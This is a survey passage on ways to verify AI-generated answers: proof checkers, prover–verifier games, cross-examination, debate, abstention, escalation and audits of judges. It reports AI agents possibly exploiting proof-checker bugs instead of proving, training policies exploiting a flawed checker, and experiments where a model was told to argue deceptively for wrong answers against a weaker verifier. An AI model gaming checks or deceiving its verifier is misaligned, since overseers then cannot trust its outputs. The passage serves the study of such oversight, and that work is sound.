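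4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. The export contains no code that could interfere with the checkers.

A proof could also be circular, assuming something equivalent to its conclusion. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing the axioms behind the main theorems and finding only Lean's three standard ones.

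Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a brief spike in discoveries in Lean's own checker and others. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the required proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. One response was to build more checkers, and Lean now has 36. Another was to write checkers that come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they never accept a false statement. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have this guarantee, and no language-model judge has a comparable one.

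#### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The claim that a − b is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a proof of it for natural numbers.

Such mismatches are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine proof. The faults included statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. In another system, a model translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. It was right about 84.5% of the answers it accepted. If the proof checker made no mistakes, the errors in the other 15.5% must have come from outside the proofs, most likely from the translation.

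Formal proof shortens the judging task to checking that the formal statement matches the original claim. No one has to judge the thousands or millions of lines that follow. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had checked the statement in advance. For a new theorem, the statement may come from the same model that wrote the proof, and a careless reader could accept a wrong statement because it looks right. Essays and medical diagnoses usually have no formal statement to prove.

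### Training against deceptive solutions

Where outside evidence isn't available, a developer can train the judge on wrong answers written to fool it. The best-known method is the prover–verifier game of Kirchner et al. (2024):

1. The developer trains a small verifier to predict whether solutions are correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
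3. The developer adds the new solutions to the training data and trains the verifier again.
4. The prover then trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky prover supplies the errors that the current verifier is most likely to miss, while the helpful prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

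The prover solved 60% of school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss by splitting the prover's work between two models. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, must rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator is given the correct answer and generates an argument for a different one.

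In the experiment, Llama 2 7B was the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was the verifier. The solver answered 57.0% of school maths problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in a version of the original game scored 22.3%, though this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

The translator preserved accuracy because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, including when that answer was wrong. It can therefore make a wrong solution clearer, and the method relies on the verifier to reject it. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier at the game's equilibrium would reject every wrong solution, but real training only approximates that equilibrium. The sneaky translator still found convincing wrong solutions in the second round, though it needed more training to do so.

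The paper shows, in a small experiment with old models, that the legibility tax is avoidable. It does not show how much the game reduces false acceptance, because it reports neither the verifier's false acceptance rate on ordinary errors nor any test with human readers.

### Cross-examination

A judge can also question the generator before deciding. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a procedure called Prover–Verifier Deliberation on multiple-choice questions:

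1. The solver picks an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can each be checked separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or asks a question about its weakest claim.
3. The solver replies, and may change its answer.
4. The exchange continues until the verifier accepts or rejects. If it has done neither after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the solver never changed it. The main test used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The table compares this procedure with two other ways of deciding which of Sonnet's answers to trust. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

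| An answer counts as reliable if | Model calls per question | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku accepts it | 3 | 24 of 46 (52%) | 84% |
| Haiku accepts it after at least one question | 6 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 73% |
| Eight separate attempts all agree | 8 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 79% |
| Three copies of Sonnet agree after discussion | 9 | 27 of 33 (82%) | 98% |

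Requiring the verifier to ask at least one question seems to have made it more careful, but it doubled the cost, and the samples are small. With this requirement, cross-examination worked about as well as checking whether eight attempts agree. The errors the two methods missed only partly overlapped. On 107 questions, Haiku accepted the answer after questioning and all eight attempts agreed. Only 4 of those answers were wrong.

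The false acceptance rate is uncertain even for this one pair of models. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report that the verifier accepted only 7 of 47 wrong answers (15%) with the same models and questions, apparently in a different run. When GPT-5.4-mini verified answers from GPT-5.4, it accepted 2 of 45 wrong answers (4%) but also rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

#### Questions the verifier doesn't understand

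Cross-examination failed when Haiku judged Sonnet's answers to 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25% of its correct ones. The accepted answers were right 15% of the time, compared with 20% for all of Sonnet's answers. That difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer to these questions was correct.

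Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it could partly evaluate and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and 73% of its correct ones, so its approval was useful but far from reliable.

#### Solvers told to defend a wrong answer

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also tested deliberate deception. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku, which wasn't told about the deception, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

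Both rates are lower than any of the rates for Sonnet's own mistakes on these questions. This doesn't mean honest mistakes are more persuasive than lies, because the deception test included every question, even those Haiku could probably answer itself, whereas Sonnet's own mistakes occurred on questions Sonnet found hard. A developer who tested the verifier only with planted lies would still underestimate how often it accepts real errors.

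The test also covers only two sets of instructions. A solver trained to make Haiku accept wrong answers might succeed much more often, and Sedoc and colleagues state that their procedure assumes an honest solver.

#### Questions with a known chance of finding the error

A solver's fluent reply to a follow-up question may be as misleading as its original answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore develop a theory in which passing a check counts as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the solver writes.

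Suppose a solver claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. The verifier can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of passing five independent checks.

Other tasks need many more checks. If a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the violation. If a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass more than 300 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. The detection rate of Haiku's questions is unknown, so the theory's guarantees don't apply to them.

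#### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, where one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Cross-examination by Haiku is close to consultancy, except that the solver normally defends its own answer.

In earlier experiments that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc summarise, including those of Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024), judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. One reason is that a consultant can hide inconvenient evidence, while an opponent in a debate has an incentive to point it out. Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. Their debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so an opponent could add useful information. On tasks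 without this difference in information, Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when they compared debate with a judge answering alone.

Debate should help most when one debater can expose what the other left out, and less when both share a mistake or the judge can't tell which objection is valid.

There is little newer evidence about persuasive debaters. The 2026 discussion between three copies of Sonnet was a different kind of debate, because no copy had to defend an assigned answer and no judge chose between them. After the discussion, the copies agreed on 27 of their 33 wrong answers, so disagreement would have flagged only 6 of the errors.

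### Abstaining and escalating

Some wrong answers will look right to any judge that is practical to run. A system can reduce the harm by declining to answer or by sending doubtful cases to a more resource-intensive check.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier to support the first option. They had a small model critique solutions when given the correct solution, and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. They trained the verifier on these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to improve its verdicts. When about 75% of the reinforcement learning examples were wrong solutions, the verifier learned to reject everything, so they switched to equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

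In use, the solver writes 16 solutions to a problem and the verifier writes 16 critiques of each. A solution's score is the share of its critiques that call it correct. The system picks an answer by a vote weighted by these scores, but abstains if the solutions with that answer average below 0.20.

The researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, a simple majority vote scored 11.4 out of 100 and the new verifier scored 32.7. Most of that gain came from abstaining. Without abstention, the verifier was right on 58.2% of questions and wrong on 41.8%, which gives a score of 16.4. Abstaining can't add correct answers, so to score 32.7 the verifier must have cut wrong answers to at most 25.5% of questions. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the same calculation gives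 a smaller drop in wrong answers, from 37.0% to at most 31.7%.

This takes a lot of compute because it needs 256 critiques per question. Abstention also can't remove the most persuasive errors, which are wrong answers rated correct in most critiques.

#### When to use a stronger check

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when a system should use a strong check, such as a human expert, instead of relying on a weaker judge. Suppose the judge's score W is an accurate probability that the answer is correct. Suppose also that using the strong check carries a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer a loss of 10, and rejecting a correct one a loss of 4. The expected loss is then 10(1 − W) for accepting and 4W for rejecting. To minimize expected loss, the system should accept when W is above 0.9, reject when it is below 0.25, and use the strong check in between.

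This rule fails when the judge scores a persuasive wrong answer above 0.9, because the answer never reaches the strong check. The researchers therefore randomly spot-check answers that the system would otherwise accept or reject automatically. If a spot check finds a wrong answer above the upper cut-off, the algorithm raises that cut-off. The adjustment is larger when spot checks are rare, because each error found then represents many undetected ones. With enough decisions, this keeps the false acceptance rate close to a chosen target, even if the judge's scores aren't accurate probabilities.

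They tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, with a strong check available for each proposed digit:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Target error rates of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Target error rates of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Target error rates of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

A target of 1% gave nearly the full benefit with 46% fewer strong checks. The savings were smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the judge's scores were less decisive. The system solved 60% of these using 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8 when it checked everything.

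The guarantee holds only on average over all decisions. A system could meet a 5% target overall and still accept most wrong answers of one rare type, because the algorithm uses only the score, not the question or answer.

Occasional strong checks are less effective during training. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was enough to turn a lasting plateau in accuracy into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that exploited the flaw.

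### An audit on the generator's own answers

Published error rates can't tell a developer how well a safeguard will work in a particular system. Haiku's false acceptance rate varied from 15% to 52% on one set of questions, with the same solver. The developer can measure the rate directly:

1. Collect questions like those the system will face, and prepare a gold check for them. This could be an answer key, a thorough set of tests, a formal proof or an expert. Neither the judge nor the people who write its prompt should see the results in advance.
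2. Have the actual generator write N answers to each question, where N is the number the deployed system will use.
3. Record the judge's verdict on one randomly chosen answer per question, and on the answer that the full system selects.
4. Apply the gold check to both answers, including those with very high scores.
5. Read the wrong answers that the judge accepted, and choose a safeguard that targets their causes.

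Take an invented system that uses best-of-16 and returns the top-scored answer only if it passes a cut-off. The developer audits it on 400 questions:

| | One random answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 216 | 304 |
| Correct and rejected | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong and accepted | 24 | 76 |
| Wrong and rejected | 136 | 16 |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 83% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 20% |

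The same judge has a far higher false acceptance rate in the second column because best-of-16 selects the wrong answers that the judge scores highest. The larger pool still gives users 88 more correct answers. But a developer who tested only single answers would expect one accepted answer in ten to be wrong, when the real figure is one in five.

The developer then looks at the other answers in each pool. In 50 of the 76 failures, at least one of the 16 answers was correct, so a better judge could have returned it. In the other 26, all 16 answers were wrong, and the system could have avoided the mistake only by abstaining or escalating.

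Many of the accepted errors are faulty calculations, so the developer adds a code check. It rejects 40 of the 76 wrong answers and 12 of the 304 correct ones. Of the 328 answers that remain, 36 are wrong, or 11%. With a sample this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 15%. If the developer designed the code check after reading these errors, the check needs another test on new questions, because it may work less well on errors the developer hasn't seen.

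This audit needs up to 800 gold checks, or 6,400 if the developer checks every answer in every pool. A smaller audit can miss serious problems. Even if gold checks reveal no mistakes among 100 accepted answers, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

The results apply only to the generator, judge and N that the developer tested, so changing any of them calls for a new audit. If the judge also provides training rewards, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of its error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. They recommend testing the judge separately with text designed to fool it, since the policy's outputs may not yet exploit the weaknesses this text would reveal.
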